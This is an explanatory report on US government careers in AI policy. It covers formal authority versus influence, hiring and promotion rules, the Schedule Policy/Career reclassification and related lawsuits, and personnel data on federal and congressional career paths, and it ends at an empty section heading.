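# Government careers in AI policy and the formal power they give

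## Government jobs in AI policy and two kinds of power

AI policy consists of the laws, regulations, spending decisions and official guidance through which governments steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. AI policymakers work in legislatures, departments, regulators and the offices of presidents and prime ministers. A few are elected, some arrive and leave with an administration, and most are permanent staff. In the United States, which has jurisdiction over the best-known AI companies, their work includes export controls on chips, tests of new models, military uses of AI and public funding for research.

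People who want to shape AI policy often hear that they should take a government job early. The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours gives a well-known version of this advice in *The US AI policy landscape*. It says newcomers should first build "career capital" (skills, contacts, credentials and a reputation that make later posts easier to get) and then use it to move to a post with more direct effect. Many who repeat the advice add that officials in the later posts can make decisions, while everyone else can only argue. Whether that is right depends on which kind of power is meant.

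### Formal authority and influence through popularity

Formal authority, sometimes called fiat power, is the legal right to make decisions that bind others whether or not they agree. It belongs to the office, so officials have it only while they hold the post, and the amount they have does not depend on how well liked they are.

Influence through popularity is the ability to affect decisions because the public or office-holders like you, trust you or fear losing you, though nobody is obliged to do what you say. It can come from standing with the public, where voters and readers listen to you and politicians therefore hesitate to oppose you, or from standing among insiders, where a few office-holders take your calls and act on your memos. People often have one without the other. A famous professor, for example, may have a million followers but no contacts in the department that writes the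 rule. The word "popularity" fits the insider kind too, because it depends partly on being liked. Politicians rely on advisers because they lack time to master every subject, and 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* describes becoming such an adviser as "partly about being someone others like and trust".

An invented case shows how the two kinds of power mix. Suppose Congress has passed a law that lets the Secretary of Commerce require AI developers to submit new models for government testing before release. A junior analyst drafts the rule, choosing which models count as advanced and what developers must hand over, and giving the testers 45 days. A department lawyer strikes out a demand for training data, which the law does not cover. An under secretary, a political appointee who has been hearing from the companies, cuts the 45 days to 30. The draft then goes to the White House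 budget office, whose regulatory staff review it and coordinate it with other agencies. The science office asks for an exemption for universities and gets one. The president's chief of staff calls the secretary to say the president would like the rule out before a summit. Meanwhile, a famous computer scientist argues on television that 30 days is far too short, and two senators take up the complaint. The secretary reads a four-page summary and signs the rule with the 30-day period unchanged.

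Once the rule takes effect, developers must comply or go to court. Only the secretary's signature could bind them in this way. The under secretary also had some formal authority, but only over subordinates, so an order to change the draft binds the analyst but not the developers. The scientist used some of their standing with the public, this time without result. The chief of staff had standing among insiders, backed by the president. The analyst is harder to classify, having written most of the rule with no right to impose any of it. Scholars of organisations call this kind of effective control "real authority".

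The two kinds of power differ in what happens when the other side refuses. A developer faces penalties for ignoring a signed rule, but a secretary who ignores a scientist's advice faces only some bad press.

Federal policy in late 2026 includes both binding and voluntary measures. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, reported that the Commerce Department issued an interim final rule on 16 November to close a loophole in its controls on AI chips. An agency can put such a rule into force before it has dealt with public comments, and this one binds exporters. The White House framework for testing AI models, finished in August, is voluntary. CBS News reported in September, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, that officials had not published it. A month later Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still could not establish which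 models it covered.

The career of Susie Wiles, until recently the White House chief of staff, shows how much influence an insider can have and how suddenly it can shift. For eight months Wiles was the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler", in the words of The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*, and coordinated the departments and agencies that deal with AI. On 6 November 2026 the president announced on his social network that she was moving to a different role, according to Phillips (2026), in *Susie Wiles, first female White House chief of staff, to leave role*. Her move left the "void" in The Information's headline. Some of her influence came from the office itself, since any chief of staff controls access to the president, but that control is not a legal power to issue rules.

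The two kinds of power also reinforce each other. Elections turn standing with the public into formal authority, and appointments do the same for standing among insiders, since presidents and secretaries give posts to people they trust. So people may need popularity to win an office even if they no longer depend on it from day to day once they hold the office.

### The kinds of post

Elected politicians include the president, members of Congress, governors and state legislators. Presidents and governors can make some binding decisions alone. Legislators mostly cannot, because they need a majority to vote with them. A member of the House of Representatives has one vote out of 435, and a senator has one out of 100, although Senate rules let a single senator delay a lot of business.

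An administration chooses its political appointees and can usually dismiss them at will, and they normally leave when it does. The most senior are secretaries, under secretaries and agency heads who need Senate confirmation. The most junior hold "Schedule C" posts, which include confidential assistants, chiefs of staff, policy advisers and communications directors, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *The Politicization of Federal Leadership*. Schedule C appointees may be very influential, but most of them advise the official who signs decisions.

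Career civil servants get their jobs on merit and stay when administrations change. Their top layer is the Senior Executive Service, which links the political leadership to the permanent workforce and includes a minority of appointees. Its career membership fell from 8,127 at the end of the Biden administration to 5,837 in January 2026, according to the Partnership for Public Service. Career posts are also less secure than they were, because a new class of posts, Schedule Policy/Career, removes job protections from officials whose work influences policy.

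Congressional staff work for either one member of Congress or a committee. They draft bills, prepare hearings, question agencies and brief lawmakers. Committee staff usually work more directly on the text of legislation. Promotion can be quick, and 80,000 Hours thinks a strong performer may go from intern to an influential policy role in two or three years. However, a member's staff can lose their jobs when the member leaves office.

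Policy fellows serve for a limited time, often with an outside organisation paying their salary. Horizon and TechCongress run two of the programmes that matter for AI. Fellows avoid many of the usual hiring hurdles. They do much the same work as regular staff, and what they draft goes out under someone else's name.

### Where the United States makes AI policy

The Executive Office of the President, loosely called the White House, contains more than 20 offices, several of which deal with AI. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president and coordinates research programmes. The National Security Council advises on defence and foreign policy, and the National Cyber Director advises on cybersecurity. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has more formal power. It prepares the president's budget, parcels out money that Congress has approved, and reviews agencies'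 draft regulations.

Most people in these offices cannot give orders to a department. This limit dates back to at least 1939, when Franklin Roosevelt's Executive Order 8248 (text from the Office of the Federal Register) described the assistants it listed as personal aides with "no authority over anyone" in the departments and agencies beyond their own immediate staff. USAFacts' *White House staff definition* likewise describes today's White House staff as advisers who do not run agencies. The president can act on their advice. An official website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, lists several executive orders on AI, the most recent dated 2 June 2026.

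The departments carry out policy and write most of the binding detail. Commerce matters most for AI. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers export controls, specifying which chips need a licence and where they may go. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, tests advanced models. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has had no permanent head since the last one resigned after a few months, and the director before that lasted days. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that, according to two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press, the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Someone at CAISI could therefore work on frontier AI every day without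 taking part in a binding decision, while someone at BIS who knows less about the models works on rules that companies must obey.

Other agencies handle parts of AI policy. The Defense Department buys and deploys military AI, the Energy Department oversees laboratories with some of the country's largest supercomputers, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigates and sues companies over deceptive claims and unfair competition. In October 2026 the president set up a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", to coordinate this work. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the FTC chairman lead it. The task force has 120 days to make recommendations to the president, and any formal authority its members have comes from their own agencies. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes rival camps within the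 administration, some encouraging oversight of new models and others wary of anything that might slow the companies down.

Congress passes the laws that give departments their powers, and it sets their budgets. Few bills on a single subject pass on their own. Most that become law are added to larger bills that have to pass, such as the annual defence bill, so the committees and staff who decide what goes into those bills have influence.

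States often act faster than the federal government. In September 2025, California enacted SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report safety incidents. New York has followed with its RAISE Act. Congress can override such laws, and in December 2025 the president signed an executive order aimed at weakening them.

80,000 Hours puts the Executive Office's staff at about 2,000 and the number of political appointees across the executive branch at about 4,000. Both figures are still about right in 2026. The staffing tables in the White House's *Executive Office of the President* (2026), a chapter of the federal budget, add up to about 1,870 full-time posts in fiscal 2025 and an estimated 2,100 in 2026. Very few of those posts are AI jobs. OSTP had 24 full-time posts in 2025 and expected 33 in 2026. The White House Office, the president's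 immediate staff, had 411 people in July 2026, including 46 on loan from agencies, according to Ballotpedia's *Trump White House has 411 employees, according to annual report*.

80,000 Hours' figure of about a tenth for the share of Executive Office staff who are political appointees looks too low, or at least too narrow. The president may hire everyone in the White House Office outside the ordinary federal rules, and that office's 365 direct employees alone make up more than a sixth of Executive Office staff.

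Of the 4,000 appointees, 1,835 held Schedule C posts in January 2026, the most in at least 40 years, and 770 were in the Senior Executive Service, according to the Partnership for Public Service. Its *Political Appointee Tracker* puts the number of posts that need Senate confirmation at more than 1,300. Together that makes roughly 3,900, and seats on boards and commissions, plus some White House jobs, make up the rest. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, describes a larger public register of over 10,000 posts, but it includes senior career officials. The executive branch has about three million people, so roughly one job in 750 is a political appointment, and nearly half of those are Schedule C posts.

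### Three claims inside the advice

"Take a government job early" packs together three claims, and any one of them could be true while the others are false.

The claim about entry is that someone who seeks a government job that involves AI policy has a fair chance of getting one. That chance depends on hiring rules, the number of openings, and the number of applicants per opening. Most federal jobs require US citizenship, so some readers don't have a fair chance.

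The claim about promotion is that an early post makes a senior one more likely. Testing it would mean following everyone who took an early post, including those who quit, and comparing them with similar people who began elsewhere. Looking only at senior officials is not enough, because even if all of them had started as congressional interns, that would not show what share of interns became senior officials. Even with the full comparison, ambition might explain both the early job and the later one. The comparison also has to count people who enter senior posts from outside government, such as Scott Kupor, a Silicon Valley veteran who co-chairs the president's AI task force and heads the federal personnel office. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on these careers, generally does not recommend a low-level civil service job as a first step, because reaching a senior one usually takes so long.

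Senior government posts are claimed to carry the right to make decisions. Statutes, written delegations of power, and the signatures on actual decisions can show much of whether a post does, but a grand title is poor evidence. An official who can sign decisions but whom a superior can immediately overrule or dismiss has less authority than the statute suggests. 80,000 Hours does not rest its case on formal authority. It holds that informal powers such as coordination and agenda-setting can matter as much or more, and that even fairly junior staff can make a big difference when decision-makers defer to them.

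Someone who wants formal authority must get into government, reach a senior post, and have that post carry the power to make binding decisions, so the odds multiply. To use made-up numbers, if one applicant in five gets in, one entrant in ten reaches a senior post, and half of senior posts carry binding power, then one applicant in a hundred ends up with that power. Someone content with influence faces better odds, because influence can begin in the first job. The remedy depends on which step is the main obstacle. If it is entry, a fellowship may help. If early posts don't lead to senior ones, it makes more sense to build expertise elsewhere and enter government later. If senior posts mostly lack authority, the person has to choose offices more by their legal powers than by rank.

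## The rules on hiring, promotion and dismissal

How executive branch staff are hired, and how easily they can be dismissed, depends on which of three services their post belongs to. The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) lists these as the competitive service, the excepted service and the Senior Executive Service. Most ordinary civilian jobs are in the competitive service, where applicants compete under common rules. The excepted service has its own hiring rules and includes lawyers, junior political appointees and many fellows. Since June 2026, it has also included about 8,000 mostly senior career officials, whom agencies can now dismiss at will.

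### Getting hired

An agency advertises a competitive post on USAJOBS, the government's jobs website. Applicants send a résumé and usually answer questions about their experience. Personnel staff reject anyone who lacks the minimum qualifications and score the rest with tests, interviews or reviews by experts in the field, giving veterans preference. The manager picks someone from a shortlist and makes a conditional offer, which becomes final after a background check. Hiring took about 100 days on average in the years just before 2025, against an official target of 80. An applicant who knows a great deal about AI can still fail the first screening if their résumé does not show experience at the level the advertisement specifies.

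Direct hire is quicker because the agency skips the scoring and the veterans' preference, though it still advertises the job. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel office, can allow direct hire where candidates are scarce or the need is critical. In December 2023, OPM allowed it across the government for several kinds of AI job.

The excepted service has seven schedules, all lettered between A and G except the new Policy/Career class. Agencies hire lawyers through Schedule A and take students and recent graduates through the Pathways programme in Schedule D. A Pathways graduate can later convert to a permanent job without competing again. The president's order of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (2026), lets agencies convert these graduates into at-will policy posts if OPM agrees. A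 graduate's first permanent government job can therefore lack protection against dismissal.

Work on military AI or intelligence usually needs a security clearance as well. People can't apply for one on their own. An agency that wants to hire them must sponsor an investigation into their finances, foreign contacts, drug use and past addresses. A Top Secret clearance can take most of a year, although agencies sometimes grant interim access. Losing a clearance can end a career in this work, and the employee has little recourse. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals may not review the reasons for denying a clearance.

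### From GS-9 to the senior ranks

Most white-collar staff are on the General Schedule, a pay scale with 15 grades of ten steps each. A master's degree usually qualifies someone for GS-9 and a doctorate for GS-11. Policy analysts go straight from GS-9 to GS-11, then rise one grade at a time. Under the time-in-grade rule, they must spend 52 weeks at one grade before moving to the next.

Suppose a graduate with a master's degree starts as a GS-9 policy analyst on Monday 11 January 2027 and gets every promotion on the first possible day.

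| Earliest date | Grade | How the analyst gets there |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | GS-9 | Wins an advertised job |
| 10 January 2028 | GS-11 | Manager promotes the analyst in the same job |
| 8 January 2029 | GS-12 | Manager promotes the analyst in the same job |
| 7 January 2030 | GS-13 | Same again if the job was advertised up to GS-13, otherwise a new competition |
| 6 January 2031 | GS-14 | Wins a competition for a vacant post |
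| 5 January 2032 | GS-15 | Wins a competition for a vacant post |

At its fastest, the climb takes just under five years, but hardly anyone rises that quickly. The early promotions are easier because agencies often advertise a "career ladder", which lets a manager promote someone up to a stated grade without reopening the job to other applicants, though the manager can decline. Above that grade, the analyst has to compete for a vacancy, and some of the other candidates will have held the lower grade for a decade.

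The time-in-grade rule is a regulation, so OPM can repeal it without Congress. OPM published a repeal in 2008, but the next administration withdrew it before it took effect. Because the rule can change, the current text (5 CFR 300.604) is worth checking before planning around the timetable. Repeal would probably speed up promotions less than one might expect, because OPM's qualification standards separately require a year of experience at the next lower level for most posts of this kind.

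The Senior Executive Service ranks above GS-15. Candidates apply for a particular post and must demonstrate executive qualifications, which OPM rewrote in 2025 to include commitment to the rule of law and to the principles of the American founding. A review board must then certify their qualifications, and new members serve a year's probation. The law does not require time at GS-15, so an outsider with management experience can enter directly. Officials in Schedule Policy/Career may also apply.

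### Political posts and Congress

An administration fills its political posts without going through this process. The president appoints some senior officials without a Senate vote. Below them are non-career members of the Senior Executive Service, who by law may hold no more than a tenth of the Service's posts across the government, and below those are the Schedule C staff. The White House personnel office usually hears of candidates through campaigns, party contacts and people already in the administration, so reputation among insiders matters more for these posts than for any other route into government.

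In July 2025 the president added another class, Schedule G. It covers political appointees who make or advocate policy, whereas Schedule C covers those in confidential or policy-determining posts, according to the Congressional Research Service. *Trump quietly hired political appointees under a new job classification* (Newhouse, 2026) reported in October that the administration has begun to use Schedule G. No regulation sets up the schedule, but OPM notes that an executive order created it and that OPM has issued guidance. Counts of Schedule C posts will not include Schedule G appointees.

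Each member of Congress is in effect a separate employer and can hire whomever they like, within an office budget and, in the House, a limit of 18 permanent staff. Offices often fill jobs through referrals or by promoting their own interns, sometimes within days and without advertising. The law protects staff against discrimination, but a member can dismiss them without showing cause. Congress is therefore often the quickest way into government AI policy work, but its jobs are among the least secure.

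### Fellowships and the people who pay for them

The president ordered the Presidential Management Fellows programme closed on 19 February 2025, though some career guides still list it. Since 1977 it had brought people with advanced degrees into agencies for two years, usually with a permanent job at the end. It was the best-known route into the civil service for policy graduates, and Pathways is the closest remaining route.

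The Presidential Innovation Fellows programme, which began in 2012 for experienced technologists, has a firmer legal basis because Congress wrote it into law in 2017. An executive order cannot abolish it, but the law does not require the General Services Administration, which runs it, to recruit any particular number of fellows. Technologists can use this route only in years with an application round.

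OPM announced a much larger scheme, the US Tech Force, in December 2025. The plan was to recruit about 1,000 technologists, most of them early in their careers, to work in agencies for two years at salaries of roughly $150,000 to $200,000. Technology companies agreed to lend managers and to consider the recruits for jobs afterwards. Most of the work is engineering, so it is a better fit for someone who can build systems than for someone who wants to draft rules.

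Horizon and TechCongress place people closer to policy work. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, recruits and trains people who know about AI or biotechnology, and supports them while they work in a congressional office, an agency or a think tank. TechCongress places technologists with members and committees of Congress. In both programmes, fellows and host offices interview each other and must both agree to the placement. A fellow who wants to stay at an agency afterwards generally has to be hired through one of the ordinary routes.

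Critics object that whoever pays for fellows gains influence over AI policy. Brendan Bordelon of Politico made the best-known version of this argument in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and now called Coefficient Giving, had paid for Horizon fellows who worked on AI in Congress and in several departments. The foundation also had ties to leading AI companies. Critics quoted by Bordelon thought its interest in catastrophic risks drew attention away from harms already happening and could lead to rules that favoured those companies. Horizon's director replied that the programme did not exist to promote particular policies. Later that year, Bordelon reported that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies were helping to pay for AI fellows placed in Congress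 by a scientific society, so the objection applies to more than one donor and more than one view of AI.

The clearest evidence from the Biden years concerns a think tank rather than a fellowship. In December 2023 Bordelon reported that staff at RAND, which had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped to draft Biden's executive order on AI. The order made developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government, as RAND researchers had wanted. RAND confirmed their involvement and defended its independence from funders. The episode is good evidence that donor-funded experts took part in the drafting and that the text came out close to their advice. It is much weaker evidence that the money changed the result, since officials who already worried about catastrophic risk may have sought out experts who agreed with them. The same doubt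 applies to fellows, because host offices can choose fellows whose advice they expect to agree with.

### Job protection and Schedule Policy/Career

For a long time, career officials could expect to keep their jobs unless they did something wrong. To dismiss an official who has completed a probationary period, an agency normally has to give notice and reasons, consider any reply, and be ready to defend its decision before the Merit Systems Protection Board, the independent body that hears appeals against dismissals.

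This protection developed mostly in the twentieth century. The Office of Personnel Management's *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026) recounts the history as part of its argument for change. The Pendleton Act of 1883 introduced hiring by examination but left managers largely free to dismiss people, as long as they did not punish anyone for refusing political services. From 1912, agencies had to give a written reason for dismissal that was connected with the efficiency of the service. Veterans gained the right to appeal to an outside body in 1944, and other staff gained it in the 1970s. When Congress rebuilt the system in 1978, it left out excepted posts of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making or policy-advocating character".

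Earlier administrations took that phrase to describe political appointees, and in 2024 the Biden administration wrote that reading into regulation. OPM's 2026 rule, in force since 9 March, also applies the phrase to career officials in posts the president names. They remain career civil servants, but an agency can suspend, demote or dismiss them without the usual procedure, and they cannot appeal to the board.

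OPM had estimated that about 50,000 posts, or 2 per cent of the workforce, might qualify. The president's order of 3 June 2026 moved about 8,000. A senior official said 97 per cent of them were at GS-15 or above, according to Bogardus (2026), in *Trump strips civil service protections from thousands of workers*. Kupor (2026), in *Executive Order Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, instructed agencies that the change took effect the day the president signed. Agencies had seven days to tell the people concerned, so some officials may have been at-will employees for up to a week before they were told.

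This changes the value of the last promotion for the analyst in the example. Most of the tens of thousands of GS-15 officials still have their protection, but those who lost it do the work that the president considers closest to policy, which is the kind of work the analyst wants to do.

### Which AI posts the order reaches

The order's appendix is a 229-page list of job titles. *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (Bednar, 2026) turns it into a dataset and counts more than 4,800 positions in 54 agencies. Several of these positions may be held by more than one person. Defense, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Treasury and Commerce had the most. The White House budget office, with 518 people, had 137 positions on the list, far more in proportion to its size than any of those departments. Most of the few officials below GS-15 whom the order covers work in the budget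 office. The Agriculture Department, with over 74,000 employees, had 81 positions on the list.

At BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that controls chip exports, the appendix lists export policy analysts at ordinary, senior and supervisory level, along with senior advisers, the chief of staff and the director of technology. It has only four entries for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is also part of Commerce and houses CAISI. All four are for policy advisers or their supervisors, and the appendix does not show whether any of them work at CAISI. It lists no scientists or engineers at the institute. The Defense Department's central AI office has one entry, a "special projects lead".

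So the order removes protection from people who write binding rules on chips, while most of those who test AI models keep theirs. That pattern fits the schedule's stated purpose better than the list as a whole does. Bednar found that many of the listed positions concern procurement, personnel and budgets, and that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had included epidemiologists and physicians. Bednar's explanation is that control over managers brings control over the daily work of everyone below them.

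More posts may be converted to Schedule Policy/Career. In June a senior official told reporters that no additions were planned, but by August the State Department was looking for further posts to convert. One employee said the effort was "moving relatively fast" (Heckman, 2026, *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers*). The same month, Wagner (2026) reported in *Federal job listings provide clues for next set of Schedule P/C conversions* that agencies had started to advertise vacancies as Schedule Policy/Career or as planned for it. Applicants can therefore sometimes see from the advertisement whether a job has protection from dismissal.

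### The case for the change and the case against

The government's main argument is about democracy. An elected president relies on thousands of career officials to carry out the programme, and those officials make real choices under powers that Congress has delegated. OPM argues that if the president cannot remove them, they can obstruct policies that voters chose. Scott Kupor, who heads OPM, told reporters that officials may hold any political views as long as these do not stop them carrying out lawful orders.

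The second argument concerns bad performance. According to the June order, barely two-fifths of federal supervisors believe they could remove a subordinate for serious misconduct, and only a quarter believe they could remove one for seriously poor performance. Supervisors may be too pessimistic, but those who expect to fail will probably not try. But the order covers only a small, senior part of the workforce, and this argument applies to all of it.

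OPM's *Initial Implementing Guidance for Schedule Policy/Career Final Rule* (Kupor, 2026) also bars agencies from demanding pledges of loyalty to the president, punishing people for their party affiliation or using the schedule to get round the rules on mass layoffs. Enforcement is the weak point, because the law under which an independent office investigates retaliation against whistleblowers excludes these policy-influencing posts. Defense One (2026) reported that officials in these posts take complaints to their own agency's general counsel instead. An export analyst who thinks a superior has punished them for reporting a breach of the law would have to complain to a lawyer who works for the same leadership.

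Critics think the change will bring back the patronage of the nineteenth century, when parties rewarded supporters with government jobs. Of the 40,500 comments that OPM received on its proposal, 94 per cent opposed it. Commenters are not a representative sample of the public, and one claimed to speak for 3,200 others, so the figure reflects how hard opponents organised more than what the public thinks. A better argument against the change is that officials who can be dismissed without a hearing may leave unwelcome points out of their memos, even if nobody is actually dismissed. Theories of bureaucracy address whether the threat of dismissal also makes people less willing to build up expertise.

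Both sides can be partly right, because a president of either party would find it easier to get policies carried out but would hear less about their flaws.

### The lawsuits

Unions and advocacy groups have been challenging the schedule since January 2025. The National Treasury Employees Union sued in Washington on the day the president revived the plan, and the judge paused the case that June to wait for OPM's rule (Karira, Price and Martire, *National Treasury Employees Union v. Trump*, 2025). Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility and two large unions combined their suits in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Unions Re-up Suit Against Trump Rule for Federal Worker Firings* (2026). Much of this litigation could not get far until the president named specific posts. The State Department's search and the new job advertisements suggest that the suits had not stopped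 the schedule by late August.

The challengers' simplest argument is that the phrase in the 1978 law does not apply this broadly. The administration's instructions to agencies extend it even to people who view or circulate draft regulations, which would include nearly everyone who works on AI policy. Bednar suspects that the administration began with 8,000 senior posts because it hoped to win the easy cases in court and add harder ones later.

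Challengers also argue that the government has not adequately justified the change. The law allows exceptions to the competitive service only where "necessary" for good administration, and in *NTEU v. Horner*, an earlier case, a federal appeals court rejected a reclassification because OPM had not justified it. The government replies that OPM has now explained itself at length. It also points out, perhaps more importantly, that the president moves the posts under the 2026 rule, and that the statute that lets courts strike down poorly reasoned agency decisions does not apply to the president.

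The officials themselves can also argue that their job security was property, which the Constitution does not let the government take without notice and a hearing. The Congressional Research Service thinks that claim is less clear if the schedule itself survives. Bednar takes the constitutional arguments seriously but expects the Supreme Court to be more hostile to them than the lower courts will be.

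### Dismissals under Article II

The administration has also dismissed career officials who are not in the new schedule. It argues that Congress cannot restrict their removal because Article II of the Constitution gives the president the executive power.

The leading case so far began on 16 July 2025, when the Justice Department dismissed Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor in Manhattan for nearly a decade. Comey says she was dismissed either because her father is James Comey, the former FBI director and an opponent of the president, or because of her perceived political views. The first question was whether the case belonged in court, since federal employees normally have to go to the Merit Systems Protection Board. Judge Jesse Furman held that it did. SDNY Blog's *Judge Furman new practice of Article II firings can be challenged* recounts that Furman could find no example of an Article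 II firing between 1883 and 1978, and concluded that Congress had not provided for them because they did not happen.

On 26 October 2026 Furman ruled the dismissal unlawful and said the government's position "flies in the face of nearly two centuries of Supreme ..." (Whisnant, 2026, *Obama judge rebukes Trump DOJ over firing of James Comey's daughter*). Comey won nominal reinstatement and back pay up to 20 December 2025, by which time the court believed she had taken another job. The Justice Department says it will appeal, and Furman has yet to decide whether the dismissal also violated the First Amendment (The Dispute Index, 2026, *DOJ defends Maurene Comey's firing; Judge Furman rules it unlawful*). The ruling came 15 months after the dismissal, so even an official who wins such a case may be out of the job for longer than the policy fight they cared about lasts.

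A single district judge cannot settle the matter for the whole government, but the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that reviews the board's decisions, may come closer. In June it agreed to have all its judges hear the case of two dismissed immigration judges, whom the board had ruled against. The court reserves such hearings for its most important cases, according to *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case* (Wagner, 2026). *Career Civil Servants Are Being Fired for Any Reason or No Reason* (Candela, 2026) calls the case perhaps the most important for federal employees since 1883, though Candela writes for a group that filed a brief supporting the dismissed judges. On 4 December, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge* (Wagner, 2026) reported that another former immigration judge's suit could go ahead.

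If the government wins on Article II, it will hardly need Schedule Policy/Career, because the president could dismiss many other career officials without first reclassifying their posts. If it loses, most of the civil service keeps its protection, but that alone would not help the export analysts at BIS, because Furman's ruling enforces the limits in the 1978 law. The administration's whole case for the schedule is that this law exempts posts like theirs from those limits.

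## What career records show about early jobs and later ones

Payrolls and personnel files are the best evidence on whether an early government post leads to a senior one, because they include the people who quit. None of the large datasets separates AI policy staff from their colleagues, so their figures are only a rough guide to AI careers.

### Career officials after an election

*Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government* (Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis, 2016) uses the records of 3.5 million federal employees from 1988 to 2011, excluding political appointees, the Defense Department and staff in classified work. It compares how often people left in the first year of a presidency and in other years, adjusting for age, education, occupation, agency, length of service and local unemployment.

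In most years, about 7.7 per cent of career members of the Senior Executive Service left. In a new president's first year, 9.3 per cent left, or about 110 extra departures from a group of 7,000. Agencies whose mission clashed with the president's politics lost more, mainly in the first three years. In the worst case the study modelled, an agency with a clashing mission and little presidential attention lost about 26 per cent of its senior career officials over three years that included a transition, compared with a baseline of about 20 per cent.

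Staff one level down, in grades GS-13 to GS-15, were instead slightly less likely to leave in a president's first year, and the drop was largest at GS-15. Bolton and colleagues suggest that these staff were waiting for their superiors' jobs. They also found that 38 per cent of career executives had held a post in those three grades during the period. The real share is probably higher, because the records start in 1988 and miss the earlier jobs of people who were already executives by then.

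We can roughly estimate the chance that someone at GS-13 will become a career executive by comparing the sizes of the two groups. In an average year the data contain about 109,000 people at GS-13 to GS-15 and 4,300 career executives. If 8 per cent of the executives leave each year, about 340 posts open, or one for every 320 people in the grades below. Even if people from those grades filled every post, their average chance would be about 0.3 per cent a year, or 6 per cent over 20 years. A policy analyst at headquarters with a good degree should have a better chance than that, because the average includes many specialists who never apply.

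A simple model in 80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019) implies that a federal employee in Washington can expect to spend 6 per cent of their career in the Senior Executive Service. 80,000 Hours guesses that the article's readers have a better than 6 per cent chance of getting in. It also assumes that a typical entrant to AI policy has about a 10 per cent chance of a senior role, but only as an input to a calculation of how many people the field needs.

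Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, studied federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 and found that when the party in power changed, turnover rose among political appointees but not in the civil service. This conflicts with Bolton's result less than it seems to, because a hundred or so extra departures at the top would hardly show in figures for the whole civil service.

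Both datasets stop before 2025, so they miss the recent 28 per cent fall in the Senior Executive Service's career membership. That fall is three times the departure rate Bolton found for a normal first year, even after counting any new arrivals. Whether it helps or hurts ambitious GS-15s could depend on whether agencies refill the posts.

### Fast promotion and early exit in Congress

Careers on congressional staff are much shorter. *Puppetmasters or Pawns?* (Kao and Ji, 2025) uses House payroll records from 2016 to 2022 to trace about 15,000 people who worked for individual representatives. The average staff member stayed in Congress for just over two years, held each job title for 1.3 years and earned just under $45,000 a year. Some of these careers were longer than the figures suggest, because the records don't cover time worked before 2016 or after 2022.

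Staff who work on legislation typically start as correspondents, answering letters from voters, and then become legislative assistants and legislative directors. The chief of staff runs the office. Each office has few senior jobs, so people often have to change offices to be promoted. About 2,800 of the 15,000 staff changed offices, and their careers in the House were nearly twice as long as those of people who stayed in one office. Moving may have helped them, but people who leave the House early also have less time to change offices.

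Furnas and LaPira surveyed staff of both chambers of Congress in 2017 and 2019. According to a summary by LegBranch, a site about Congress, average tenure was 3.1 years, 65 per cent of staff planned to leave within five years, and 43 per cent planned to leave by the end of the current two-year Congress. Between 40 and 45 per cent saw the private sector as their next step, and about half of those wanted to become lobbyists. These plans are an imperfect guide to what staff go on to do. *Polarization and the Ties That Bind*, which surveyed staff and checked a year later who had left, found that unhappiness with colleagues was associated with wanting to leave, while age, education and type of office were associated with actually leaving.

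Many people who leave Congress go into lobbying. LegiStorm, a company that tracks congressional staff, counted 866 members and staff who made that move in 2025. They still work on policy, and some will return to government, so a short stay in Congress isn't always a failed career. But such short stays do mean that most people who start there are not moving towards a senior government post.

Turnover creates vacancies for those who stay. According to Furnas and LaPira, most staff who manage a policy portfolio have only one or two years' experience in Congress. This makes it believable that an intern could reach an influential role in two or three years, as 80,000 Hours says. 80,000 Hours' *Congressional staffing* adds that newcomers can often move into legislative work after one or two years, and later to a committee. Its main example is George Tenet, who started as a legislative assistant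 and became director of central intelligence. The Senate, where jobs tend to be more influential, has fewer openings. LegiStorm's staff turnover score for 2025 is 0.29 for the Senate and 0.72 for the House, on a scale where 0.5 means that half of an office's staff, weighted by salary, left within a year.

Getting the first permanent job is harder than moving up from it. More than 5,750 interns worked in House members' offices in 2025, according to First Branch Forecast's *When Interns Become Infrastructure*. Kao and Ji's figures imply that about 2,500 staff leave those offices each year (435 offices with 13 people each, staying a little over two years). So there are more than two interns for every vacancy, even counting the senior jobs that no intern could get. Some interns return to university and never apply, which improves the odds for the rest.

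Kao and Ji also estimated how much staff matter once hired. Nobody records who drafts which bill, so they compared offices before and after a staff member moved. If the new office introduced more bills and the old one fewer, they attributed the change to the person who moved. By this measure, staff account for at least 40 per cent of the gap between productive and unproductive offices. People promoted to chief of staff contributed less to bills than they had before. Most bills die in committee, so these results are better evidence about drafting than about power. Still, someone who took the job to write AI law may do less of it after a promotion.

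### Senior White House staff

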